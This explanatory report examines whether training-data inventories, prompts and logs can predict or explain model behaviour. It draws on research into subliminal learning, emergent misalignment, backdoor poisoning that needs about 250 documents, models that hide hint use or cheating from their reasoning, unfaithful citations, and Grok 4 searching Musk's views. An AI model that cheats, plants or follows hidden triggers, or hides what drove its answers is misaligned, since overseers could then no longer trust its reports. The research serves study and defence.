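Outsiders can rarely see both what a developer trained a model on and how those data affected it, so it is hard to tell whether a fuller inventory would have helped predict the model's behaviour. Researchers who train models themselves know every example. They can train two copies of a model on different data, compare the results, and ask whether someone who had read the data, or an accurate description of them, would have foreseen the difference.

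### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a trait from a teacher model through data that seem unrelated to it. Cloud and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025, mainly with OpenAI models that outsiders can no longer fine-tune. A replication by van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026), used small open models.

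The experiment started with Qwen2.5-7B, a model from Alibaba. One copy, the teacher, was given a system prompt saying that it loved a particular animal, actor or politician. The teacher then continued lists of random numbers. Replies that weren't correctly formatted lists were discarded, and a fresh copy of Qwen, the student, was fine-tuned on 10,000 of the rest. A control student was fine-tuned on lists that Qwen had produced without the system prompt. Both students then answered neutral questions about their favourites. When the teacher's system prompt had named Donald Trump, its student named him in about 78% of answers, compared with about 0.06% for the control.

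Nobody could have predicted this by reading the lists. A simple classifier trained to separate a biased teacher's lists from control lists scored 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. More specialised tools may do better. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) cites a method for picking out such examples from an otherwise harmless dataset.

Ordinary prose can also pass traits from one model to another. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), student models were trained on a biased teacher model's paraphrases, which had passed strict checks for faithfulness. The students' preference for dolphins rose by 19 percentage points when the text was unrelated to dolphins, and by 18 points when it contradicted the preference.

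The effect is unreliable, though. Van der Weijden and colleagues found almost none in Ministral, and some Qwen students became less likely to name the animal their teacher favoured. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect depends on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. In their experiments it disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also weakened when they changed the system prompt. One student named the wolf in about 50% of answers with the system prompt used in its training, but in only 13% with an empty one. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, later found the effect with all the weights trained, so "artifact" seems too strong. The effect is still hard to predict, even for someone who knows to expect it, because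 it varies so much with the model, training method and prompt.

### What an entry for the teacher would reveal

Cloud and colleagues found that a preference for owls passed between models with the same base, but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) proposes that a preference shifts the numbers a teacher model generates in ways that depend on arbitrary details of its weights. On this account, a student that starts from the same weights links numbers to preferences in the same way, so learning to copy the numbers also moves it towards the preference. An unrelated model links them differently, so the preference does not transfer.

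Tang and colleagues tested how much the teacher and student need to share. They used small open models that differ in known ways, such as their random starting weights or the order of their training data. The table covers students that learned from a biased teacher's number lists. A run counts as a success if the student's preference was stronger than every control student's.

| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median rise in preference among successes (percentage points) |
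|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Every row is well above chance, so transfer doesn't require a shared model, but sharing one makes it much more common and much stronger. However, pairs from the same model had no consistent advantage when students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token instead of from finished lists.

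Reading the data does not reveal subliminal learning, but an inventory could flag it. If an entry named Qwen2.5-7B as both the source of the lists and the student's starting point, an informed reader would know that a trait might have passed from teacher to student, and could then test the teacher. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* likewise suggests that tracking where data came from and testing the model that generated them may work where filtering the content does not.

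But the same entry would also fit the control student, because Qwen2.5-7B wrote the control lists too. Only the teacher's system prompt differed. An author could record that prompt under the G7 element on how synthetic data were generated, but the G7 doesn't specifically request it there.

Testing the teacher also has limits. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to answer in French only when the prompt contained a female name. Anyone who tested it without using a female name would have found nothing unusual. A student trained on the teacher's number sequences answered in French to 23.5% of prompts with a female name and to none with a male name. In another experiment, they altered the teacher to cheat in a computer chess game. Its students, trained only on numbers, tried to cheat in 58% of games, compared with at most 7% for students of unaltered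 or randomly altered teachers.

An upstream model may be able to pass on a bias without writing any of the training data. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method in which a biased model only scores existing examples, and the student trains on those that best match the bias. Tang and colleagues report that this can transfer a preference between model families. Llama played a similar part in SmolLM3, since its ratings helped select web pages that someone else had written. But Llama was rating how educational the pages were, and nobody had deliberately given it a bias, so the experiments show only that a bias can be passed on this way.

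### Flawed code with and without a stated purpose

Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on requests for code paired with answers that contained undisclosed security flaws. The resulting model wrote flawed code, as expected, but it also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, including answers about killing people and taking over the world. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. In a control experiment, the requests asked for flawed code for an educational purpose. The model trained on these still wrote flawed code but did not become broadly misaligned.

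A developer could describe either dataset as "6,000 programming requests, with answers that contain security flaws". This description would be correct, complete and more specific than most entries in published inventories, but it wouldn't distinguish the training data of the model that talked about killing people from that of the model that didn't. Someone who read the requests would notice the educational purpose, but would have had little reason to think it important before the experiment.

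Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, suggest why it matters whether the request explains the flaws in the code. Flawed code from a helpful assistant is surprising, and training can make it less so by shifting the model towards malicious behaviour in general. If the request already explains the flaws, there is less need for a general shift. They got a similar result by adding one sentence, describing the assistant as malicious and evil, to the training examples. When that sentence was present during training and removed afterwards, the model learned to write flawed code but showed far less misalignment elsewhere.

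The control is imperfect. Tan and colleagues found that some system prompts could still bring out broad misalignment in models trained on data with an educational purpose. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) also treats the difference between the two datasets as a matter of degree.

Training on harmless examples can also make a model misaligned. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned a model on answers that expressed unpopular tastes in art, music and literature, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. It became somewhat misaligned, while a model trained on popular tastes did not. In a separate test, *Position* (2026) reports that 5.9% of a model's coherent replies were misaligned after training on a dataset of aesthetic preferences. A list of declared inputs could describe both of Tan and colleagues' datasets as "questions and answers about personal taste",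 and few readers would expect either to cause misalignment.

Replications suggest that emergent misalignment is less universal than it first appeared. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the original rate of 20% came from eight questions that the researchers had picked for their interesting answers, and that the rate was 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, then trained 12 open models on flawed code and on secure code, using two random seeds for each. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion weights, became significantly more misaligned from the flawed code with both seeds. Three others did so with only one seed.

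The length of training mattered too. In one run with DeepSeek-V3.1, the model had learned 93% of the flawed-code task after 8 of 40 steps, but it became more misaligned than its control only later. So to predict the misalignment, a reader with every training example would also have needed to know the base model, the seed and the number of steps. Someone with access to the model itself might do better. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity on the test questions, measured before fine-tuning, could help predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards.

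### A few documents among millions

A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a certain phrase. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested how many harmful training documents it takes to create one. The team, which included researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. The harmful documents were meant to make a model produce gibberish after the trigger.

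The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker would control a certain percentage of the data, but the number of documents predicted much better whether the attack would work.

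Gibberish is easy to measure and fairly harmless. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the backdoor would survive realistic post-training, and further training on clean text slowly weakened a similar backdoor, so it is uncertain whether so few documents could affect a finished commercial model.

Entries for whole datasets are far too coarse to reveal a problem of this size. In the EU's summary, for example, 250 documents on a small website would change neither the list of large public datasets nor the list of top domains. Even access to the data might not help. If 250 of the 332 million documents in *OPEN-1B*'s dataset were harmful, an auditor who read a random sample of 10,000 would have less than a 1% chance of seeing any:

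1 − (1 − 250 / 332,000,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.0075

The auditor would have to read about 920,000 to have an even chance. A software search would help only an auditor who knew what to look for.

### When clean data strengthen an effect

Checking each dataset separately can miss effects that appear only when the datasets are combined. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports such cases. The researchers fine-tuned student models on number lists from a teacher model instructed to answer only in German. Every prompt in this dataset contained the same trigger name. The students still answered in English, even when a question included the name. When the researchers added a much larger set of ordinary number lists, without the name and from a model with no instructions about German, the students answered in German to 72% of questions that included the name and to none of the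 others.

Longer training doesn't explain the difference, because training on the first dataset alone for just as many steps had no effect. Clarke and colleagues suggest that the ordinary lists provide a contrast. In the first dataset, the name and the number task always appear together, so training can link German to the task, which never comes up in normal conversation. The ordinary lists show the same task without German, which leaves the name for training to link German to.

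The same pattern appeared in an image classifier and in a test of misalignment. In the misalignment test, one set of training examples had almost no effect on its own. Combined with clean examples, it led to misaligned answers in about 16% of cases, but only under a system prompt from the training data. An inventory could describe both datasets accurately, and testing each one separately could reveal no problem.

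Knowing the proportions of a training mixture, including how much clean data a developer added, wouldn't be enough to predict the effect either. The amount of clean data made little difference in Souly and colleagues' experiments, but more of it usually strengthened the effect in Clarke and colleagues' experiments. Clarke and colleagues also cite an earlier study of subliminal learning in which the effect nearly vanished when a quarter of the data came from an unbiased teacher.

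### From fine-tuning to pretraining

Most of these results come from fine-tuning, often with models of fewer than 10 billion weights. A fine-tuning dataset is small and its examples are usually alike, so they push the model in a similar direction. The model also sees these examples at the end of training, when little or nothing follows to undo their effect. In pretraining, the same examples would be scattered among billions of others. Clarke and colleagues didn't test pretraining. Tang and colleagues studied models at different stages of pretraining, but passed on the preferences by fine-tuning. Their strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after training that had damaged the student's general language ability.

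The findings on subliminal learning therefore apply most directly to post-training, where developers train on other models' outputs. They are weak evidence that a few thousand number lists in a pretraining dataset would give a commercial model a preference for a particular politician. But tests on small models can also understate a risk. Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent emergent misalignment from flawed code only in the largest open models they tested, and someone who had tested only the small ones would probably have dismissed the effect.

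### Filtering data to remove knowledge

Pretraining experiments also provide the best evidence that data can predict behaviour. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether removing documents about a subject would keep a model from learning it. They chose areas of biology that could be relevant to biological weapons. They trained several models of the same design, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens. One model got the full dataset, and the others got versions filtered to remove documents on the subject. The stricter filter removed 8–9% of all documents, many of them probably harmless.

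As a reader of the filtering record would have expected, the filtered models did much worse on questions about the subject. When they had to judge each possible answer without seeing the others, they did no better than guessing. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not noticeably fall. The deficit lasted through attempts to teach the models the missing material with up to 10,000 further training steps.

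A reader could have predicted this from a single line in an inventory, such as "documents on this subject removed before pretraining". Yet O'Brien and colleagues note that although some leading developers mention filtering harmful content out of their pretraining data, none gives precise details of what they removed, how much, or how well it worked.

Filtering has been less predictable for behaviour that doesn't depend on particular facts. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies that removed toxic and other harmful text from pretraining data. After safety training, the filtered models were sometimes easier to trick into giving harmful answers than the unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering can remove precise knowledge because it comes from a small share of the documents, whereas a general tendency can come from many kinds of text. This hypothesis fits the experiments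 with flawed code, in which models learned to give harmful answers from examples that contained none.

The distinction between knowledge and tendencies isn't always clear. Schreiber and Goldstein also fine-tuned 12 models on reckless medical advice, and all 12 became more misaligned on a test that included questions about safety and harm. A careful reader of the data could have guessed this, because the training examples were close to what the test measured.

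For the washing-machine shop, a record showing that the AI developer had removed every page about old appliances would be good evidence that the model hadn't learned the fifteen-year-old machine's error code. A record showing that the developer had kept those pages would be weaker evidence that it had, since models don't retain everything they're trained on. The owner couldn't tell from either record whether a chatbot without the information would say so or invent an answer. The owner could also undo the effect of the filtering by uploading the right manual. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models answered questions on the missing subject well when the prompt included a passage with the answer.

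## Experiments on whether answers come from the prompt or from memory

O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could answer questions on a subject missing from their training when the prompt included a passage about it. More often, the fact is in both the model's weights and the prompt, so the answer could come from either. If the washing-machine shop logged every prompt, retrieved document and tool call, the log would show that the guarantee page was in the context when the chatbot told a customer "two years", but not whether the chatbot could have given that answer without it.

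To test whether an answer comes from the prompt or from memory, researchers change the context and run the model again. They can remove the document, replace a fact in it, or alter or remove the passage the model cites.

### Asking without the document

If the chatbot still answers "two years" after the owner removes the guarantee page, the model can probably supply the answer from its weights. But it may have used the page before it was removed.

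Abbas and colleagues measured how often a model repeats a false value from its prompt when it can recall the correct one. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the relevant fact without any passages for 220 of the claims they tested. When they put a false value in the passages, the model gave that value for 191 of the 220. So a model's ability to recall an answer is weak evidence that it answered from memory.

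The same test works on search agents, which are models that run repeated searches before answering. BrowseComp's questions are designed to require a lot of web browsing. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports that the model MiniMax M2.5, with every tool removed, still answered 44.5% of them correctly in at least one of four attempts. A reader of its search log on those questions would think it relied on the searches, although it could often have answered without them.

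In a second test, the researchers left the search tool in place but removed every document that supported the right answer. Six models then scored 6.2% on average, compared with 26.1% when they had no tools. The researchers conclude that agents use search mainly to confirm what they already suspect, and do badly when they find no confirmation. That may be true, but an agent that found no evidence and sensibly declined to guess would also score lower. Some of the remaining documents also looked relevant and could have misled the agents.

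Even an irrelevant document can change what a model takes from its weights. Jeripity Venkata cites a 2024 study by Cheng and colleagues in which models failed to give the answer they had learned in training in over 60% of cases when an unrelated passage came before the question. A model's answer without documents is therefore an imperfect guide to what its weights contribute when documents are present.

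The test gives much clearer results when the answer can't be in the model's memory. *LiveBrowseComp* also introduces 335 new questions, each depending on an obscure fact from the previous 90 days. All the models scored below 2% without tools and between 28% and 43% with them, so nearly all the correct answers depended on something the agents had looked up. People with a search engine solved about 30% of both the old set and the new one, so the new questions weren't simply harder. On *EvoBrowseComp* (2026), a similar set of fresh questions, models scored below 11% without web tools and below 50% with them.

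### Replacing a fact in the document

A more direct test puts the prompt and the model's memory in conflict. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) took passages that contained the answer to a question and replaced that answer with a different one. For example, they edited a passage saying that the United States declared war on Germany in 1917 so that it named Taiwan instead. A model that then answered "Taiwan" had used the passage, while one that answered "Germany" had used its memory.

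They counted only questions that the model had answered correctly from the original passage, and defined the memorization ratio as

M = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

where p_o is the share of questions on which the model gives the original, stored answer and p_s is the share on which it gives the substitute. If a model gives the stored answer to 30 questions and the substitute to 70, the ratio is 30 / (30 + 70) = 0.3.

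The formula counts only replies that match the stored answer or the substitute. If the researchers ask 50 more questions and the model gives some third answer to each, the ratio is still 0.3, although the model has now given the stored answer to only 20% of the 150 questions. Such replies were common in 2021. Even when Longpre and colleagues replaced an answer with another name for the same thing, such as "Simon Peter" for "Saint Peter", their model gave a third answer at least 15% of the time.

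A low ratio is also ambiguous. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) points out that the model may never have known the original answer, and so had no remembered answer to conflict with the document.

The early results are now mostly of historical interest. Longpre and colleagues tested a T5 model they had fine-tuned to answer questions from a single passage. Its memorization ratio, which measures how often a model gives the remembered answer instead of the one in an edited passage, was 0.295 on questions it had trained on but only 0.015 on questions whose answers had not appeared in that training. On familiar questions, the ratio rose from under 0.15 for the smallest version to at least 0.5 for the largest, which suggested that bigger models might increasingly ignore their documents. But adding edited passages to the training data lowered the ratio from 0.295 to 0.026,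 and *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) reported ratios below 0.036 on one set of questions and below 0.085 on another when the model had trained with many passages at once. The ratio depended heavily on how developers had trained the model to use passages.

### What current models do with a false document

When a document in the prompt conflicts with what a model remembers, current models usually follow the document. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave five models a false one-sentence statement, such as one naming the wrong director for a film, and then asked a question about it. In a second version, the model answered the question before seeing the false statement, which was then presented as a new source that disagreed. A third version, which used 100 of the 450 questions, included instructions to answer from the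 model's own knowledge because the document might contain errors.

| Share of answers that followed the false statement | Statement and question only | After giving its own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 50.6% |

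In the first column, Claude's memorization ratio is below 0.01. This isn't directly comparable with Longpre and colleagues' figures, because Jeripity Venkata also included facts that the models didn't know. Claude answered only 52% of the questions correctly without a document, so on many of the others it may have had no good reason to reject the document's false answer. Once a model had committed to an answer, how well known the fact was did matter. Claude then switched to the false answer on 95.3% of the most obscure subjects but only 71.7% of the most famous ones.

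The instructions made by far the largest difference. When told to use only the document, all five models followed it every time. Claude went from almost never using the document to always using it, even though the question and the false statement were the same as in the last column. One line in the shop's system prompt, which has no field of its own in an AIBOM, could therefore largely determine whether the chatbot relies on the manuals or on its training.

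Instructions don't always work this well. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) asked GPT-5.2 the same questions in several ways to find the answers it gave consistently, then gave it passages that agreed or conflicted with those answers. When told to rely only on the passage, it was about 31 points less accurate if the passage implausibly contradicted its earlier answer than if the passage agreed. When told to use only its own knowledge, it was 89.2% accurate with passages that agreed, 71.8% with implausible contradictions and 33.7% with plausible ones.

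The studies used different models, but the difference in documents probably also affected the results. Jeripity Venkata used bare statements, mostly about films and other creative works. Sun and colleagues used longer passages on questions with more than one defensible answer. A well-argued article is harder to set aside than a single sentence, so the near-perfect compliance in the first study may not carry over to a shop with hundreds of pages of manuals.

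Abbas and colleagues found that the result also depends on how far the replacement is from the truth. They changed dates in the passages and counted how often Qwen2.5-7B still gave the original date. It did so in 4.6% of cases when the new date was 2 to 5 years away, 8.2% when it was 18 to 40 years away, and 16.3% when it was 120 to 200 years away. Rejecting an implausible date, such as one that puts the iPhone in the nineteenth century, is reasonable, so the test partly measures how believable the edit was.

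Small editing mistakes can distort the figures even more. At first, Abbas and colleagues changed the passages but not their titles, so a model could still read the original year in a title such as "2016 Summer Olympics". When a model answered with that year, they counted the answer as coming from memory. Correcting the mistake lowered Qwen2.5-7B's rate of answers attributed to memory from 18.7% to 8.2%.

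Some answers drew on both the passage and the weights. In about a quarter of cases, the larger Qwen2.5-14B's answer included the planted value, the value from memory and an objection that the source looked wrong.

Memory can also affect an answer without supplying it. *MemoReason* (2026) describes a test in which models reasoned about texts with familiar content and versions with the same structure but fictitious content. Scores fell by up to 15.7% on the fictitious versions. But when models got those questions wrong, they rarely gave the real-world fact. They seem to have been better at reading about things they already knew. A memorization ratio would miss this, because it counts only answers that match the stored fact.

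All these experiments make the document conflict with the weights to see which one the answer follows. In ordinary use the two mostly agree. If the chatbot repeated "three years" from an altered guarantee page, that would show that the page can override the weights, but not that the original "two years" came from the page.

### Citations that support an answer and citations that produced it

Many chatbots cite documents, but a citation can be correct without being faithful, because the document may support the answer without having influenced it. Wallat and colleagues use the term post-rationalisation for when a model answers from memory and then finds a document that agrees.

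To look for it, they used Command R+, which Cohere had trained specifically to answer from documents. They asked it questions and collected its answers and citations. Then they took a short phrase that the model had cited a source for, such as "Emperor penguin", and added only that phrase, with no information about penguins, to the end of a different document. They asked the question again to see whether the model would now cite the altered document for that phrase.

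| Document to which they added the phrase | How often the model cited it for the phrase |
|---|---|
| A random document | 12% |
| A relevant document that it had not cited before | 57% |
| A document that it had cited for something else | 55% |

The phrase also appeared in the new answer 63–70% of the time, and the percentages cover only those cases. Wallat and colleagues suggest that the model was often matching words instead of identifying where it had found the information.

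The 57% figure comes from one model and from phrases the researchers planted to tempt it, so it doesn't show how often ordinary citations are unfaithful. Adding text to a relevant document may also have changed how the model used that document, so some of the new citations could have been faithful. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that their test assumes this didn't happen, and that checking would require looking inside the model.

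*How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) examines the internals of a model with 8 billion weights. Abbas and colleagues summarise its finding as two parallel processes, one that produces the answer and another that picks citations by shallow rules of thumb. If other models work this way, their citations are more like suggestions for further reading than records of where the answers came from.

Abbas and colleagues' own results suggest the same thing. In the four largest models they tested, 89% to 100% of claims from memory had a citation, about the same as for claims from the passages. Asked when the Seljuk Empire began, Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered 1037 and cited two passages, although the researchers had changed the date in those passages to 1866.

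Abbas and colleagues then tried to detect such claims automatically, but a program that checked whether any passage supported the claim did no better than guessing. They consider this unavoidable, since a model that answers from memory picks a passage that agrees with its answer. In their experiment, however, the passages had been edited to contradict the remembered answer, so a better program should have detected the conflict. Their argument is stronger for ordinary use, where the cited passage supports the answer and there is no conflict to detect.

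Removing passages one at a time and measuring how much less probable the answer became worked only slightly better. This method scored between 0.54 and 0.67 at distinguishing memory from passages as the source of an answer, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Redundancy was again the problem, because the other passages or the weights often hold the same fact.

The best method compared the model's probability for the disputed word with and without the passages. It averaged 0.79, but it was wrong about most of the claims it flagged. Abbas and colleagues explain that the method detects what the model already knew, which often differs from what the model used.

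### Whether written reasoning mentions the hints

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. If those steps always included everything that influenced the answer, logging them would make many of these experiments unnecessary.

Researchers test whether answers come from the prompt by planting hints in it. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) asked 12 open models 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with one that pointed to a wrong answer. Some hints attributed the answer to a Stanford professor, some to the model itself in an earlier conversation, and some to unauthorised access to the answer key. If a model switched to the hinted answer, Young treated the hint as the cause and used another model, Claude Sonnet 4, to judge whether the written reasoning acknowledged the hint.

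The models switched to the answer in a text hint 10,276 times, and they acknowledged the hint in their reasoning in 69.7% of those cases. The acknowledgment rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended little on model size. It was 79.4% for the stolen answer key hint, 53.9% for the professor hint and 35.5% for the hint about the model's own supposed earlier choice. The hint probably didn't cause some of the switches, because models don't always answer the same way twice, and this would make the measured rates slightly too low.

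These figures are much higher than those from the 2025 experiment by Chen's team on which Young's is based. According to Young, that team found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young got 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, but Young's hints were more explicit, the version of the model may have differed, and the two teams judged acknowledgement differently, so the higher rate doesn't show that the model had become more likely to acknowledge hints. Even in Young's data, judging the same answers a second way raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%.

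In a rougher count based on keywords, the models mentioned the hint in their reasoning about 87.5% of the time, but in their final answers only 28.6% of the time. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in its reasoning 93% of the time and never in its answer. Young suggests that models suppress the information, but replies to multiple-choice questions may simply be too short to include it. Either way, the shop's customers usually see only the reply, so they are less likely to learn about the hint.

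Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found it on standard test questions, though less often in reasoning models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models for cheating, which it defines as completing a task by unintended or unauthorised means. Every model it tested tried to cheat. The models often didn't mention this in their reasoning, and they didn't reliably admit it when asked. AISI concludes that detecting cheating will probably require robust monitoring methods.

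Written reasoning is still worth logging. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) notes that monitoring it can catch far more misbehaviour than monitoring actions and final answers alone. If the reasoning mentions a hint, that is decent evidence that the hint mattered, but we can conclude little when the hint goes unmentioned.

### Grok 4 and Elon Musk's views

In July 2025, soon after Elon Musk's company xAI released its reasoning model Grok 4, users noticed that the model sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. Its declared inputs did not explain this behaviour. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reproduced it on the first attempt by asking which side Grok supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians and requesting a one-word answer. Grok searched X, the social network that Musk owns, for posts from Musk's account that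 mentioned Israel, Palestine, Hamas or Gaza.

Willison hadn't mentioned Musk, and the visible system prompt contained no instruction to consult him. For controversial questions, its instruction was to "search for a distribution of sources that represents all parties/stakeholders", according to Briefly's *New Grok AI model surprises experts by checking Elon Musk's views*. But when the data scientist Jeremy Howard asked about the same conflict, 54 of the 64 citations in Grok's answer were about Musk, according to *Grok searches for Elon Musk’s opinion before answering tough questions*.

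xAI soon gave an explanation, which Willison (2025) quotes. When someone asked Grok what it thought, the model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion. It also knew that it was Grok 4 and that xAI had made it, so it searched for what xAI or Musk had said in order to align itself with the company. Willison had already suggested that the behaviour came from a chain of inferences of this kind and not from an explicit instruction.

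xAI changed the system prompt and published the new wording. The prompt now stated that Grok should not form its preferences from its developers' public statements, and The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk’s views* (2025) reports that it also promised "a fix to the underlying model". This suggests that xAI considered the prompt a temporary remedy for something in the weights.

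xAI's explanation is plausible, but it leaves out the most important step. Many chatbots know which company made them, and this alone doesn't explain why Grok took it as a reason to adopt the owner's politics. Something in training may have encouraged the link, deliberately or by accident, and xAI didn't identify it. MarketBeat's *Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views before answering questions* adds that xAI had released the model without a system card, so outsiders had no account of the training to consult. They also couldn't rule out further instructions that Grok hadn't revealed. Even if the new prompt stopped the searches completely, that would show only that a prompt can override the tendency, and the tendency could remain in the weights.

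### Lists of permitted tools and records of calls

An inventory of Grok 4 could correctly have listed its system prompt and its ability to search X. But an entry for a search tool covers every search the tool allows, from washing-machine reviews to Musk's posts about Gaza. One particular query surprised people, and they learned of it because Grok displayed its searches as it ran them.

A list of permitted tools describes what a system can do, so a record of calls is needed to show what it did. The record should include the exact query, the time and the result. The result mattered more than the query in another incident that xAI described. When people asked Grok for its surname, it had none, so it searched the internet and found a viral meme in which it had called itself "MechaHitler". A record of the search would have contained that page, but listing "web search" as a permitted tool would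 have given no warning of it.

The gap grows as agents do more on their own. The agents in *LiveBrowseComp* had three tools, for searching the web, reading pages and running code, but could take up to 250 steps on each question. The code tool can run any program the agent writes, so one entry on the list covers an unlimited range of actions.

Some agents can also find new tools while they work. Suppose the shop lets its chatbot search an online directory of services, and the chatbot picks a spare-parts supplier's price checker that didn't exist when the owner wrote the inventory, so the inventory couldn't have listed it. The owner could declare the directory and restrict which entries the chatbot may use, but only a record made at the time would show which tool it chose. That record should also include the tool's description and version, because the supplier could later change both.

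Even a full record of an agent's calls doesn't show why it made them. *LiveBrowseComp* traced the key information in each search query to the place where it first appeared. For every model checked, more than half of the queries came from the model's own reasoning rather than from anything it had retrieved. When a search returned evidence for the right answer, that evidence appeared in the agent's reasoning or final answer within the next three rounds in only 25% to 32% of cases, depending on the model. An auditor who counted every retrieved document as a source would therefore have counted far too many. However, an agent may sometimes use evidence without mentioning it, so the share of cases in which it used the evidence could be higher.

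### What logs establish

A good log records what the model received and which tools it called, but not whether the answer depended on any of it. The shop's owner could use one to prove that the chatbot called the order-lookup tool before it gave a delivery date, or that it booked a repair nobody had requested. That is enough for many disputes, such as a complaint about an unwanted booking, where it doesn't matter whether the chatbot's reasoning was faithful.

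A complete log also lets the shop find an answer's source by elimination. If nothing in the context mentions the old machine's error code, the answer "a blocked drain pump" must have come from the weights, either as something the model learned or as a guess. This works only if the log holds everything the model received, including any system messages the AI developer inserted, which the shop may be unable to see. Elimination also can't identify which training documents contained the fact.

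When the fact is also in the context, the owner can take the saved context for a question about returns from the log, change "45 days" to "60 days" on the policy page, and rerun the same version of the model. The owner should do this several times because the answers may vary. If the chatbot now answers 60, it was following the page. If it still answers 45, the owner should search the rest of the context for an older copy of the policy.

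## Tracing an output back to known training data

A log can show by elimination that the answer "a blocked drain pump" came from the weights. Finding out which training documents led to it requires the training data, which for most models only the developer has. Someone with the data can search it for the words of the answer, or estimate how the answer would change if the developer had trained on different documents.

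### Searching for the same words

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a search tool that Ai2 offers with its open OLMo models. The tool highlights passages of an answer that appear word for word in the training data and shows the documents that contain them. For OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, it searches all 3.2 billion training documents (about 4.6 trillion tokens), including those used in post-training.

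The tool first finds every stretch of the answer that occurs in the data and isn't part of a longer match. A stretch can't cross a sentence boundary or split a word. Scanning trillions of tokens for every answer would take too long, so Liu and colleagues built an index in advance that sorts every position in the data by the text that follows it, much as a dictionary sorts words. The longest match for a piece of text is right beside where that text would go in the index, so a single lookup finds it. An average answer of 458 tokens took about 4.5 seconds.

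Many of the matches are common phrases that could come from anywhere. To remove them, the tool multiplies the frequencies of the tokens in each stretch, which gives a low score to stretches that are long or contain rare words. It keeps the lowest-scoring stretches, up to 5% of the number of tokens in the answer (23 for a 458-token answer), and retrieves up to ten documents for each. It then ranks the documents with BM25, a standard search formula that gives higher scores to documents that share words with the question and answer, especially rare words.

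When an OLMo model wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, the tool found web pages containing the same words. It also found post-training data containing one step of the model's solution to a competition maths problem, the calculation of a binomial coefficient.

A match proves provenance reliance, meaning that the document was in the training data. The owner of a repair forum could use such a tool to check whether the forum's threads were included. But Liu and colleagues warn against reading the matched documents as causes of the answer, or even as evidence for it. The model may have learned about the Space Needle from hundreds of other pages that word the fact differently, and the matching page may have made no difference.

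A missing match doesn't prove much either, because a model can learn a fact from a paraphrase or a page in another language. The 2026 paper *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking* tested the tool on computer code after renaming some variables and functions. It found that the tool did much worse than a rival method on passages of more than 15 tokens, because each new name broke the match into short pieces that many documents shared.

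### What influence functions estimate

The direct way to measure counterfactual reliance is to remove a document and retrain the model. Influence functions, which come from statistics, estimate the result without retraining. They approximate how a particular output would have changed if training had given one document slightly more weight.

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied them to language models with up to 52 billion weights. For a training document z and a quantity f, such as the log-probability of the answer "a blocked drain pump", the formula is

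influence of z on f = −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

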